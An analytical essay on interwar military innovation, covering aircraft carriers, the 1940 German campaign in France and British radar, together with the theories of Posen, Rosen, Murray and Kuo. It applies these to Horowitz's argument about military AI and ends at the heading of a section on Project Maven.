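# The interwar military innovation analogy for AI: carriers, blitzkrieg and radar

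## Carriers, armoured warfare and radar, 1918 to 1942

Between 1918 and 1939, the major powers had access to similar aircraft, tanks and radio equipment, but some used them far better than others. Historians of military innovation have returned most often to three cases: the aircraft carrier, the German victory over France in 1940, and British radar. They usually conclude that a force's organization and its ideas about fighting mattered more than having a machine first, and since the 2010s analysts have applied that conclusion to artificial intelligence. The three cases support it to different degrees.

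In this literature, an invention is the creation of a new device or technique, whether or not any military uses it well. Alan Beyerchen's chapter *From radio to radar* (1996) gives an example. In 1904 a young German, Christian Hülsmeyer, showed shipping companies a patented device that picked up radio waves reflected from objects up to about five kilometres away. They were impressed, but nobody bought it. A military innovation is a major change in how a force organizes itself and fights, intended to make it more effective. Doctrine is a force's taught and shared account of how it will fight. An operational concept is a more specific idea of how to combine units and weapons to win a campaign, such as fighting a fleet across the Pacific to reach the Philippines. Combined arms means using tanks, infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft together, so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

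### Aircraft carriers

Britain began with a long lead in carriers. *Sizing the Carriers* (Tangredi, 2021) counts five British carriers in commission and two more under construction by the time of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States commissioned its first carrier that year, the Langley, a slow converted coal ship. Japan commissioned the Hōshō, which *Passing the Baton* (Kowner) identifies as the first ship in any navy designed and built as a carrier.

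The treaty capped total carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan, and limited any new ship to 27,000 tons. An exception let the Americans finish two half-built battle cruisers as the large, fast carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted two big hulls of its own. Tsukamoto, in *Naval Air Operation*, thinks the treaty held Britain back because its rivals got modern ships while it had to make do with old ones. That seems only half right, because the treaty classed carriers as experimental and set no minimum age for replacing them, as Russell (2021) notes in *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*. Britain lacked the money to replace its carriers. According to van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, Britain's early lead then became a handicap, because the old ships restricted the design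 of the aircraft that flew from them and officers drew the wrong lessons from exercises with unsuitable ships.

All three navies expected battleships to decide a war at sea. Aircraft would find the enemy fleet and then spot for the guns, watching where shells fell and radioing corrections when the gunners could not see their target. The Royal Navy held this view most firmly. It had also lost most of the people who might have argued against it, because in 1918 Britain merged its naval flyers into the new Royal Air Force (RAF), where officers got promoted by believing in strategic bombing. From 1924 the two services shared control of carrier aviation, and the RAF was responsible for designing and producing the aircraft. Van Tol notes that the RAF also opposed larger air groups on carriers, since every naval aircraft came from the same limited supply.

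Geography also influenced British carrier design. Britain had to plan for war with Germany and Italy within range of land-based bombers, so it built carriers with armoured decks and small hangars. The Illustrious, which entered service in 1940, had room for 36 aircraft. Even a navy with full control of its own aviation might have chosen a similar design.

American development of the carrier as a striking force began with war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where students moved model fleets across a floor under rules that the staff kept in line with real performance data. By the early 1920s, the games had shown that while a battleship fires continuously, a carrier delivers its strength in one pulse of as many aircraft as it can get into the air together, then has to wait for them to return. The number of aircraft in the air therefore matters most, the side that strikes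 first has a large advantage, and the enemy's carrier is the first target.

Captain Joseph Reeves, who ran the college's tactics department, took command of the Langley in 1925 and set out to launch more aircraft at once. The ship's officers doubted that more than 12 could operate safely. Reeves raised the number to at least 42, according to *Incubate Innovation* (Mayer, 2019), and in 1928 the ship launched 35 aircraft in seven minutes. Much of the gain came from parking aircraft on the flight deck instead of sending each one below after it landed. The same methods allowed the Lexington and Saratoga to carry more than 80 each.

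The navy tried these ideas at sea in the Fleet Problems, large annual exercises in which two sides manoeuvred freely against each other. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011) explain in *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* that results from Newport often supplied the hypotheses. Results from the exercises were then used to revise the rules of the games. In Fleet Problem IX, in 1929, Reeves took the Saratoga away from the battleships, evaded the defenders and launched 83 planes, by Mayer's count, in a mock attack on the Panama Canal. The umpires then ruled that the ship had been sunk several times.

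None of this would have lasted without officers willing to stake their careers on flying, and Rear Admiral William Moffett, who headed the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from its founding in 1921 until his death in 1933, gave them a reason to. After a presidential board reported in 1925, Congress reserved command of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations for aviators. Few aviators were senior enough for these posts, so the navy sent promising older officers, including Reeves, through a short course as air observers. Moffett also fought off the campaign for a separate air force. In Britain, the creation of one had taken pilots away from the Royal Navy. He was careful with the battleship admirals, and in testimony to Congress he stressed scouting and spotting and presented raids as a secondary use. Some historians suspect he was disguising his real intentions.

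By 1941 the US Navy had made less progress with carriers than the usual account implies. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, finds that the official reports on the Fleet Problems dwelt on operational shortcomings, and that Admiral Ernest King's guidance of 1939 still warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Van Tol could find no record of games at Newport in the 1930s on how to use several carriers together, and the navy had to work that out in battle. After the costly carrier engagements off Guadalcanal in late 1942, the captain of the Enterprise wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine", and the Pacific Fleet issued one only in mid-1943. *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic*, a paper from the Naval History and Heritage Command, is partly right to reject the story that battleship admirals ignored the aeroplane. The interwar navy produced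 ships, trained people and a habit of testing ideas, but not a finished carrier doctrine.

Japan had much of what the Americans had: a naval aviation department from 1927, a staff college and a test unit that worked closely together, and from 1928 a permanent carrier division that trained with the fleet. Geoffrey Till's chapter *Adopting the aircraft carrier* (1996) concludes that all three navies underestimated air power at sea, the Japanese least. Jones credits Japan with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots at the start of the war. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Daniels (2023), *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, that an entrenched Japanese hierarchy missed the carrier's value compared with the battleship's.

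Japan fell short in personnel. About 90 per cent of American naval pilots were officers, whereas about 90 per cent of Japanese naval pilots were enlisted men, so few of them could rise to command. Tsukamoto found that only three of the captains of Japan's twelve operational carriers at the start of the war were former pilots. Vice Admiral Nagumo, who led the attack on Pearl Harbor, was not an aviator either. The Japanese navy also had only roughly 3,500 pilots, against more than 6,000 in the US Navy and Marine Corps. To man the Pearl Harbor force, it took experienced men from other carriers and even instructors from training units. Japanese planners expected one decisive fleet battle, with long-range bombers on the Pacific islands sharing the work, and a small elite of pilots might have been enough for that war.

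Daniels writes that after the battle of Midway, in June 1942, Japan produced only seven carriers "between 1942 and 1943" while the United States produced ninety. The ninety must include escort carriers, small slow ships that protected convoys and ferried aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Carrier Designations and Names* counts 102 American carriers commissioned in the whole war, and the breakdown by Hone and colleagues of 17 large, 8 light and 77 escort carriers adds up to the same figure. The dates also look wrong, because ninety by the end of 1943 would leave only twelve for the rest of the war, and ten of the large carriers alone entered service after 1943.

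A fairer comparison is between the 17 large ships, a few of which came too late to fight, and the Taihō. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Carrier Versus Carrier (Us Versus Them)*, the Taihō was the only large fleet carrier that Japan both built during the war and got into battle. The gap is still enormous, but it reflects shipbuilding capacity more than doctrine, and it opened too late to explain the results of 1942. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute stresses that the US Navy fought Coral Sea, Midway and Guadalcanal with ships from the peacetime fleet.

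### France, 1940

*The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995, English translation 2005), by the German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, is the main challenge to the familiar account of the French campaign. In that account, which a Hoover Institution commentary on army reform repeats, Germany confounded its enemies by coordinating aircraft and armour.

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked with 2,439 tanks against 4,204 French, British, Belgian and Dutch ones. About 60 per cent of the German tanks were light models with machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon, and the best French tanks had thicker armour than any of them. The Allies also had more bombers and fighters, 4,469 to 3,578, but many French aircraft were in depots or under repair and Britain kept much of its force at home, so Germany had more ready for action at the front, 2,589 to 1,453. The claim that both sides had equal means and differed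 only in method is therefore sound for tanks but doubtful for aircraft.

The French and German armies planned to use tanks differently. French doctrine called for a methodical battle, in which infantry advanced in planned stages, covered by heavy artillery fire and supported by tanks. France had armoured divisions, but it spread a large share of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. Germany put its tanks into ten combined-arms panzer divisions, each with its own motorized infantry, artillery and engineers. Heinz Guderian, the officer who did most to promote these divisions, had read the British tank theorists closely. He led three of the ten divisions in 1940, though The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* states that he led all of them.

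Radio let German commanders direct their divisions on the move. Nearly every German tank had at least a receiver, so a company commander could redirect the whole company mid-battle. Most French tanks had no radio, and their crews relied on flags or orders given beforehand. In many French tanks, the commander sat alone in the turret and had to load and fire the gun as well as command. German officers also used mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and the subordinate chooses the method. Guderian drove close behind the leading troops with a radio vehicle, while the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio at his headquarters outside Paris.

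The effect showed at Sedan, where Guderian's infantry and engineers crossed the river Meuse on 13 May under an air bombardment that lasted hours. The local French commander had tanks and infantry for a counter-attack that evening, but they moved off only the next morning, after the first German tanks had crossed. By 20 May the panzers had reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

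Frieser accepts all of this but denies that it amounted to a prepared doctrine of lightning war. He points out that German rearmament aimed at a long war and that only 16 of the army's 157 divisions, ten panzer and six motorized infantry, were fully motorized. Most of the rest marched, with horses pulling their guns. The first plan for the campaign was a conventional push through Belgium. Erich von Manstein proposed a thrust through the wooded hills of the Ardennes instead, but the army command resisted the idea so strongly that it moved him to another post, and his plan prevailed only after Hitler took it up in February 1940. After crossing the Meuse, Guderian raced west in defiance of superiors, including Hitler, who feared for the open flank and several times ordered a halt. German military writers rarely used the word "blitzkrieg" before the war, and it became the name of a system only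 after the victory. In his account, the German leadership then came to believe in that system and planned the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union around it, but the invasion failed.

This rules out blitzkrieg as a national strategy, but I think most of the account of German methods below that level still holds. The panzer divisions, the radios and mission command all existed before May 1940. Wolfram von Richthofen had also worked out how to use dive-bombers just ahead of the army during the Spanish Civil War. The Strategy Bridge traces the preference for fast, decisive land battles back through the interwar army to the Prussian staff of the nineteenth century, and Frieser also sees a combination of old ideas of manoeuvre and new machines. But the scale of the victory also depended on a gamble that most German generals disliked, and on Gamelin's decision to send his best mobile reserve towards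 the Netherlands, far from where he turned out to need it.

### Radar

Britain started late on radar but put it to use quickly. The Air Ministry had asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government scientist, about a radio death ray. In February 1935 he showed instead that an aircraft flying through a radio beam gave a detectable reflection. In September his team demonstrated detection by radio pulses, and the government authorized a chain of coastal stations the same month. According to *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System* (Lynch, 2019), the first five stations received £60,000 in December, the system ran continuously from the spring of 1938, and 20 stations lined the east coast by September 1939, at a total cost of about £10 million. The system could detect aircraft out to 120 miles and gave roughly 20 minutes' warning. It missed anything below about 1,000 feet, and operators needed skill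 to read its displays, but the RAF put it into service and corrected the faults later.

Radar was meant for air defence from the start, although much of the RAF gave priority to bombing. Its leaders had long believed that bombers would always get through, and they had underfunded fighters. Hugh Dowding, who took over the new Fighter Command in 1936, disagreed. So did Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence spending, who bought more fighters than the RAF had requested. A committee under the scientist Henry Tizard worried early on about how to get warnings to pilots in time. RAF crews at Biggin Hill began working out how to use radar before the stations could supply real reports, practising interceptions with simulated ones in 1936 and 1937.

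A raid from Norway on 15 August 1940 shows how the system worked. The times here come from Derek Wood and Derek Dempster's *The Narrow Margin* (1961). At 12.08 radar operators picked up aircraft more than ninety miles off the Firth of Forth and estimated that there were at least twenty, later raising the figure to thirty. They telephoned range, bearing and height to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London. Staff there merged overlapping reports from different stations into a single track and telephoned it to the map tables of the fighter groups and the sectors under them. Group and sector controllers then "scrambled their Spitfires and Hurricanes" (*Radar Saves The Day*, *Invention & Technology*). The group chose the squadrons, and the sector controller steered them by voice radio, while direction-finding stations used the fighters' own signals to locate them. At about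 12.45 the Spitfires of 72 Squadron met the raid off the Farne Islands, where radar had placed it, but found around a hundred aircraft, about three times the estimate.

That was 37 minutes from first echo to first contact, which was generous. On the Channel coast a squadron might have 20 minutes or less, and a Spitfire needed more than ten minutes to take off and climb to 20,000 feet. Chain Home also faced out to sea, so once a raid had crossed the coast, the Observer Corps had to track it by eye and ear.

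German radar sets were better than British ones in several respects. The Freya had a higher resolution than Chain Home and was easier to move and turn, and a column in Engineering News (2016) contrasts the German aim of "best" with the British one of "good enough". Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* gives the Freya a range of 90 to 150 kilometres, somewhat less than Chain Home's, and the more precise Würzburg a range of about 35 kilometres. But Germany had nothing like Dowding's network to support its sets. The US Department of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) attributes this to competing agencies and research programmes that communicated poorly. On 18 December 1939 a Freya detected British Wellington bombers about seventy miles out over the North Sea, but the fighter station that received the report did not believe it. German fighters still found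 the bombers and shot down about half of them.

Germany knew what radar was for before 1940, and *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* is right to list the contrary belief as a myth. It also lists as a myth the pivotal role of radar in the Battle of Britain. The evidence for that is less clear, because nobody can rerun the battle without radar. Lynch allows that the Luftwaffe might have failed anyway, though with more British fighters destroyed on the ground and more bombs on cities. German mistakes also helped Britain. Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, decided that attacks on radar and sector stations were ineffective and turned to other targets. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* attributes this decision to his failure to grasp how much the defence depended on those stations. Germany also had less reason than Britain to spend money on early warning, because in 1940 it was on the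 attack, with an air force built to support an army.

The same method worked at sea, where the Royal Navy was for once ahead of the Americans. Its carriers in the Mediterranean blunted Italian air attacks by combining radar warning with specially trained officers who directed the defending fighters by radio. American observers reported on the practice, Hone and colleagues write, and in July and August 1941 William Halsey's staff tried it in exercises with the radar-equipped carrier Yorktown. The method became the basis of the US fleet's air defence.

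## What scholars concluded from the interwar cases, and what they left out

Three books did the most to turn these episodes into general explanations of why militaries innovate. The political scientists Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen each wrote one, and the historians Williamson Murray and Allan Millett edited the third. All four think a new machine changes little until a force reorganizes around it, but they disagree about who makes the force reorganize and when.

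### Why militaries innovate

Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares France, Britain and Germany between the wars. He treats armed services as bureaucracies that, left to themselves, usually keep the doctrine they have, because a new one disrupts training for years and devalues what senior officers know. In his account, the pressure to change comes from the balance of power. When a rival grows more dangerous, and especially when a state has no strong ally, civilian leaders examine military plans they would normally leave to officers, and force changes. They lack the expertise to design a doctrine themselves, so they look for a dissenting officer who can. His main case is British air defence, where ministers such as Inskip insisted on fighters and Dowding supplied the expertise. He interprets Hitler's support for Guderian and Manstein similarly. French leaders, who hoped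 Britain would share the burden of a war, mostly left their army's doctrine alone.

Rosen doubted that outsiders could do this, because senior officers control promotion and a minister's favourite dissenter may have few followers. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argued that peacetime innovation begins when respected senior officers see that their security environment has changed and develop a new theory of victory, an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They turn the theory into concrete tasks that officers can train for, then open a path to high rank for younger officers who specialize in those tasks. In his account, this takes about a generation. Rosen's main case is Moffett and American naval aviation, and he finds the same pattern in the US Marines' amphibious landings and the US Army's use of helicopters.

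Rosen treated two other kinds of innovation separately, wartime and technological. In wartime a service gets feedback from combat, but it learns only about what it has decided to measure, so the crucial step is to redefine what counts as success. American airmen, for instance, did not work out how to choose targets for strategic bombing until the Second World War. In technological innovation, the choice of which weapons to develop, the main problem is uncertainty about future enemies and costs. Rosen recommended keeping research flexible and putting off large purchases until more is known.

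Murray and Millett's *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) grew out of work for Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, who wanted to know how armed forces had handled earlier periods of rapid change. He suspected that another revolution in military affairs was coming, meaning a change in technology, concepts and organization that makes the previous way of fighting obsolete. The book compares several countries across seven fields, from tanks to submarines. In *Two Lectures* (2002), Murray summed up the American record for a Pentagon audience, concluding that education, experimentation and leadership mattered most, and that technology and resources "were only enablers".

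Murray emphasizes having a specific problem to solve. The US Navy and Marine Corps planned for a war with Japan. The German army, which the Treaty of Versailles had kept small, became interested in mobility because it had to think about holding off France and its eastern allies. Murray also stresses honesty about evidence. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army in the early 1920s, set up 57 committees to study the First World War. He told them to ask which situations nobody had foreseen, how well prewar ideas had worked, and which new problems still had no solution. Murray knows of only one other major effort of this kind, at the headquarters of the American commander John Pershing. Third, he emphasizes institutional culture because he thinks the habits a force forms in peacetime determine how well it adapts in war.

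The lecture's executive summary exaggerates when it credits war games with creating American carrier doctrine before the navy had an operational carrier. The Pacific Fleet did not issue a carrier doctrine until 1943.

Posen and Rosen disagree most directly about Fighter Command. Rosen objected that British airmen had worked on air defence since the German raids on London in the First World War. Dowding had also run the RAF's research and supply before he took over Fighter Command, so he was hardly a maverick whom ministers had rescued. But civilians also played a part in Rosen's own best case. Moffett championed a career path for naval aviators, and Congress wrote part of it into law. Both cases fit a more modest claim, that civilians can speed up or protect a change that officers have already begun.

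The two theories also differ on timing. Posen expects services to change when danger is close. If Rosen is right, a service that waits for danger will lack the experienced captains and colonels it needs. Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) describes a case that fits Posen's theory poorly, because French politicians did intervene. In 1928 they cut conscript service to one year, partly because they distrusted a professional army. French officers believed that one-year conscripts could manage only slow, methodical operations, and wrote their doctrine accordingly.

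Murray emphasizes the importance of a specific problem, but his own evidence includes an exception. The US Army Air Corps developed many new ideas about strategic bombing with no particular opponent in mind. It had little means of testing them before the war, however, and Murray writes that its doctrine hardened into dogma, so that airmen had to learn the same lessons several times "at the cost of many lives". A specific problem may matter less for starting innovation than for exposing mistaken ideas.

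### Organization and invention

Scholars usually conclude from these cases that doctrine and organization mattered more than invention. The standard argument, made in an article in War on the Rocks, is that all the powers that had fought in the First World War developed tanks, aeroplanes and radios afterwards, but "only Germany developed the blitzkrieg." This treats the interwar years as a kind of experiment. If everyone had the same equipment, equipment cannot explain why the results differed.

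For carriers, the premise holds at the start. In 1917 Britain lent the US Navy a naval engineer, Stanley Goodall, whose work followed recent British designs and became the basis for the first American carrier plans. Mayer finds that the Langley was no major technological improvement on British ships. By the late 1930s the two navies had different ships and very different aircraft, partly because of how each had organized its aviation. The premise fails altogether after 1942. According to a survey of the literature in Military Strategy Magazine, earlier historians credited the success of the American carrier forces largely to shipbuilding and better aircraft, while later ones stressed how uncertain the battles of 1942 had been.

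The experiment also requires an agreed best way to use a carrier. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo, in *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020), denies that there was one. Britain used carriers differently from the United States because it had bases near its likely theatres of war and faced land-based bombers in all of them. Kuo finds that British methods worked for the first couple of years of the war, and he rejects cultural bias, bureaucratic rivalry and lack of money as explanations for the difference. His argument is persuasive for the armoured decks but less so for the aircraft, because the RAF was responsible for their design and supply.

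In 1940, France and Germany had roughly equal access to technology, but their forces were not equally equipped. French industry could make radios, but the army fitted few to its tanks because its doctrine of methodical battle seemed to need few. Germany's advantage in aircraft ready at the front had causes besides doctrine, including when each country rearmed.

Whether radar itself or the organization around it mattered more depends on the comparison. Organization looks decisive when Britain is compared with Germany in 1940, because Germany had good radar sets but no comparable network. But the invention looks decisive when Britain in 1940 is compared with Britain in 1934. The RAF already had an Observer Corps, telephone lines and operations rooms by then, but nobody could reliably track a raid while it was still far out at sea. The technology and the organization also developed together,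 since the RAF was rehearsing how to use radar before the stations were ready, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, came to a similar view of the 1991 Gulf War. He argued that the coalition's advanced technology and Iraqi failings had multiplied each other's effects, because unskilled troops' mistakes had far worse consequences against new weapons than they would have had against older ones. He rejected both the orthodox explanation, which credited the technology, and its main rival, which stressed the Iraqi failings.

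"Organization" also covers opposite arrangements. Fighter Command worked because controllers on the ground directed pilots closely, while the panzer divisions worked because commanders at the front could act without waiting for orders. Charles Miller's *An Adaptive, Innovative ADF* (2025), a review of this literature for the Australian army, explains that decentralized command lets many units experiment, but that, as Rosen noted, a strong centre can push a good idea past reluctant subordinates. Miller favours Michael Hunzeker's solution, drawn from the First World War, of giving junior commanders moderate freedom while keeping training and doctrine under central control. This fits the German army fairly well but Fighter Command poorly.

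The general claim holds only in a narrower form. Among powers that could build much the same equipment, organization and doctrine explain a good deal about who used it well in the first campaigns. They explain less as a war goes on and industrial output matters more, and their early importance does not show that invention was secondary.

### Innovation that makes a force worse

All three books are about why militaries innovate, and they draw mainly on cases in which innovation helped. Rosen did consider bad innovation, but he reported that an extensive search had found no clear-cut case of it in the US military, whose mistakes all seemed to be failures to innovate. Adam Grissom reviewed the field in 2006 and found that scholars hardly ever studied a reform as an innovation unless it had made a force more effective, so their cases cannot show how risky innovation is.

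Rosen's finding is open to doubt even for the United States. The Air Corps expected bombers to fight their way to distant targets without escorts, a new idea that led to heavy losses. In the 1950s the US Army reorganized its infantry divisions into five "battle groups" each to fight on a nuclear battlefield, but abandoned this "pentomic" structure within a few years. Miller calls it a relatively harmless example of a bad innovation. The structure might have done more damage if the army had needed to fight a major war with it.

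Kuo has made the fullest case that innovation can damage a force. His article "Dangerous Changes" (*International Security*, 2022) centres on British tank forces. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, compares them with Germany's and adds two American comparisons from the early Cold War, one on the pentomic division. In October 2025 he was finishing a book on the subject, according to the Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025).

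His causal chain begins with overcommitment, when a government gives a service more to do while cutting its money and manpower. Officers begin to doubt that they can carry out their missions with existing methods, and they become receptive to radical proposals that promise to do more with less. Since there is no spare money, the service pays for the new capability by running down older ones before anyone has good evidence that the new one works. In war, the new capability cannot do the job alone. The enemy exploits the gaps that the older skills used to cover, and units have to relearn those skills in combat.

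Interwar Britain matches the first step closely. The empire was at its largest, and under the Locarno Treaty of 1925 Britain guaranteed the borders between Germany and its western neighbours. But the army had shrunk from about 3.5 million men at the armistice to 350,000 two years later. From 1919 the cabinet told the services to budget on the assumption of no great war for ten years, and the army was cut the most.

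J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, two officers who became well-known writers, wanted fast forces made up almost entirely of tanks. These would strike deep into an enemy's rear while infantry and artillery followed to hold the ground. They promised that such forces would win a European war, police the empire and cost less than the army Britain had. By the end of the First World War, the British army had learned to attack with infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft together, but Fuller and Liddell Hart believed the new forces would make most of that coordination unnecessary.

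The army tested the idea, and the results were poor. In 1927 it assembled the world's first fully mechanized combat brigade and set it against an infantry division and horsed cavalry in a race for high ground. The infantry marched overnight and got there first. In 1934 a larger mechanized force had three days to break through and wreck the enemy's rear, but motorized opponents got behind it with mines and anti-tank guns and blocked its retreat. Liddell Hart thought umpires overrated anti-tank guns, and many tank officers blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander. They had some grounds for complaint, because the vehicles were often unsuitable and the directing staff had designed some of the exercises to expose the tanks' weaknesses. But the army went ahead with the idea without better evidence. Its last prewar armoured division had only one infantry battalion, while four later became standard.

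Liddell Hart's own account, in which conservative generals ignored the tank's early advocates, dominated until the 1980s. The National Interest's *No End of a Lesson* gives a related account, in which the armoured force declined steadily because imperial duties left too little money for new equipment and new thinking. Kuo accepts that the army was poor and overstretched but thinks this made its ideas about tanks more radical.

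The German army, the comparison case, was small and, until the 1930s, poor, but it had one main task, a war in Europe, and governments that shared its wish to escape the limits of the Versailles treaty. In the 1920s it considered two radical schemes, a small professional force that would strike before the enemy had mobilized and a guerrilla war against invaders, and adopted neither. Instead it waited for rearmament and then added engines and radios to the combined-arms methods of 1918. Miller summarizes Kuo as finding that the British concept was in many ways the more radical innovation, but the German one worked better.

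The two armies met in the North African desert between February 1941 and November 1942. British forces began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery, on the kind of open ground their theorists had imagined, but they fought badly for most of that period. German units relied on anti-tank guns to stop enemy armour, and British tanks that attacked without infantry and artillery had no good way to silence them. The British army recovered only as it went back to using infantry, tanks and artillery together.

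Germany's better anti-tank guns and aggressive commander, Erwin Rommel, could also help explain the British defeats. But British field artillery could have dealt with many of the guns, and Rommel led the Axis forces through much of the British recovery as well as the defeats, so neither explains the whole pattern. The causal chain is less certain than the judgment about British tactics, because the two armies differed in many ways besides the gap between their tasks and their budgets.

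The US Navy was also short of money and was planning a campaign across the whole Pacific, yet its work on carriers turned out well. One difference is that it never gave up its battleships to pay for them. The danger may therefore come from discarding older skills, which a service can do because it is overcommitted or for other reasons.

Kuo wants slower and more rigorous testing of new weapons and concepts, which goes against most current advice on defence procurement. Miller proposes a compromise in which militaries move quickly when war seems close or a change is easy to reverse, and slowly when undoing a mistake would mean rebuilding the force. By that standard, the British tank forces should have changed slowly.

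Two other writers question the value of even successful innovation. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues in *Innovation and Adaptation in War*, which The Signal (2025) discusses, that rivals copy and counter new technology so quickly that the benefit of having it first soon fades. Christopher Tuck of King's College London (2023), drawing on the historian David Edgerton, warns that armed forces fetishize novelty. They tell military history as a series of revolutions in which innovators beat conservatives, and then look for the next revolution in the hope of a quick, easy victory. This hides how much older technology stays in use. The German army of the Second World War, for example, used more horses than the British army of the First. It also encourages planners to prepare for a single future. Tuck prefers flexible organizations to detailed predictions. He points out that Posen,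 despite his interest in innovation, wrote in 1984 that neither innovation nor stability is good in itself.

### 1872 to 1914 as an alternative

Murray himself had doubts about the interwar period as a guide. He notes that combined-arms tactics, submarine warfare, strategic bombing and carrier warfare had all appeared in early form by November 1918. Officers in the 1920s could not see how these would develop, but they knew roughly where to look, and most of them had a specific opponent in mind. He thought that armed forces in 2002 had neither advantage, and suggested that the years between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War, 1872 to 1914, might be a closer parallel.

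In that period industrialization was changing whole societies as well as their weapons, and Murray writes that the implications "were clear to no one". Railways, smokeless powder, machine guns and quick-firing artillery arrived within a few decades, while western Europe went more than forty years without a major war to test ideas about them. Armies sent observers to wars elsewhere, such as the Russo-Japanese War of 1904-1905. But Murray finds that military institutions tend to take from past wars only what agrees with their preconceptions, and the armies of 1914 still expected attacking infantry to prevail.

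Part of his contrast is out of date, because American planners now have a definite opponent in China. If the older period is nonetheless the better match, it is less encouraging than the interwar one. No great power had worked out in advance how to fight the war that began in 1914, and all of them learned through enormous losses. Murray's modest advice for such conditions is that military leaders, who will always get part of the problem wrong, should try to get it less wrong than their opponents and then adapt faster.

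## Applying the lesson to AI, 2018 to 2023

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the AI version of this argument in detail in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He was responding to claims like Vladimir Putin's in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He thought such claims focused on who develops the technology and neglected who can use it. He warned that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy, which invented the carrier but was surpassed by others.

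### Horowitz's argument

Horowitz calls AI an enabler, like the internal combustion engine, because it has many uses. A missile or a tank has one main purpose, whereas AI can steer a drone, sort images or help a commander plan. He also calls it a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for a technology, such as electricity, that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs complementary changes to produce its benefits. An enabler is not in itself a military innovation, and Horowitz wrote in 2018 that no armed force was yet using AI in a way that would count as one. He added that AI in warfare had not even reached the stage of the first tanks in the First World War.

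This made it awkward for Horowitz to apply his own theory, which he had built on mature innovations in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Adoption capacity theory holds that the money and organizational change an innovation requires determine who adopts it and how fast it spreads. To assess the money required, Horowitz looks at unit cost and whether the technology has a commercial market, because firms in many countries will copy something they can sell. To assess the organizational change, he looks at whether the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the standing of the people who run the force, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Carriers require a lot of both money and organizational change. The Soviet Union tried to master carrier warfare for decades and failed, and in 2018 China's navy was only starting to become competent after twenty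 years of work.

In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reworked one of Horowitz's important cases, the spread of suicide terrorism, and found that it did not support his theory once they had corrected problems in his research design. They think the main influence was the incentive to find a way to hurt a technologically superior enemy. If they are right, a force's need for an innovation matters as well as its capacity to adopt it, which is close to Murray's point about having a specific problem to solve.

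Training an AI system costs far more than copying it. An armed Reaper drone controlled by an algorithm would look the same as one with a remote pilot, because only the software differs, and software is easy to copy. But training the algorithm takes a great deal of computing power. If computing power on that scale stays expensive, only the richest countries and companies will produce the best systems.

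Horowitz could not know how much military AI would come from commercial research, so he worked through two scenarios. In one, most of it does. Rivals then catch up quickly, which reduces the first-mover advantage, the lead a country keeps from adopting something before its rivals. Countries with plenty of capital but few recruits, such as Australia, have a strong reason to compete. Horowitz compares this to the contest among industrial countries over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century, which had many more participants than the space race. Since countries have technology of similar quality, they may try to win by numbers, or by organizing and training their forces better. His example of winning through better organization and training is Germany's victory over France in 1940, although the two sides were less equally equipped than he suggests.

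In the other scenario, the most important uses are purely military. An algorithm that coordinates a whole operation at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart for rivals to copy, and secrecy would slow them further. The leading militaries would gain more from moving first and lose more by failing to adapt. Power might shift among the United States, China and Russia, but most other countries would fall behind.

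The financial and organizational halves of the theory can lead to opposite predictions, because commercial AI may be easy to obtain and still hard to use well. Horowitz makes this point more clearly in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, a later essay from the Covid-19 pandemic. He writes that even when rivals copy a technology quickly, bureaucratic politics will leave some militaries better placed to exploit it. So the levelling effect he describes applies mainly to access to the technology, and less to results in war.

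Horowitz's argument concerns narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He expected such systems to matter most to militaries over the following two decades, and he set artificial general intelligence aside. To show how uncertain the field was, he cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. He also doubted that any country would get far enough ahead in general AI to lock in its lead. In the later essay he gives that possibility more weight, writing that an algorithm that could write other algorithms and work in many domains would give whoever had it first a substantial advantage. His conclusion about limited first-mover advantages therefore depends on AI staying narrow.

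### Project Maven and the carrier drone

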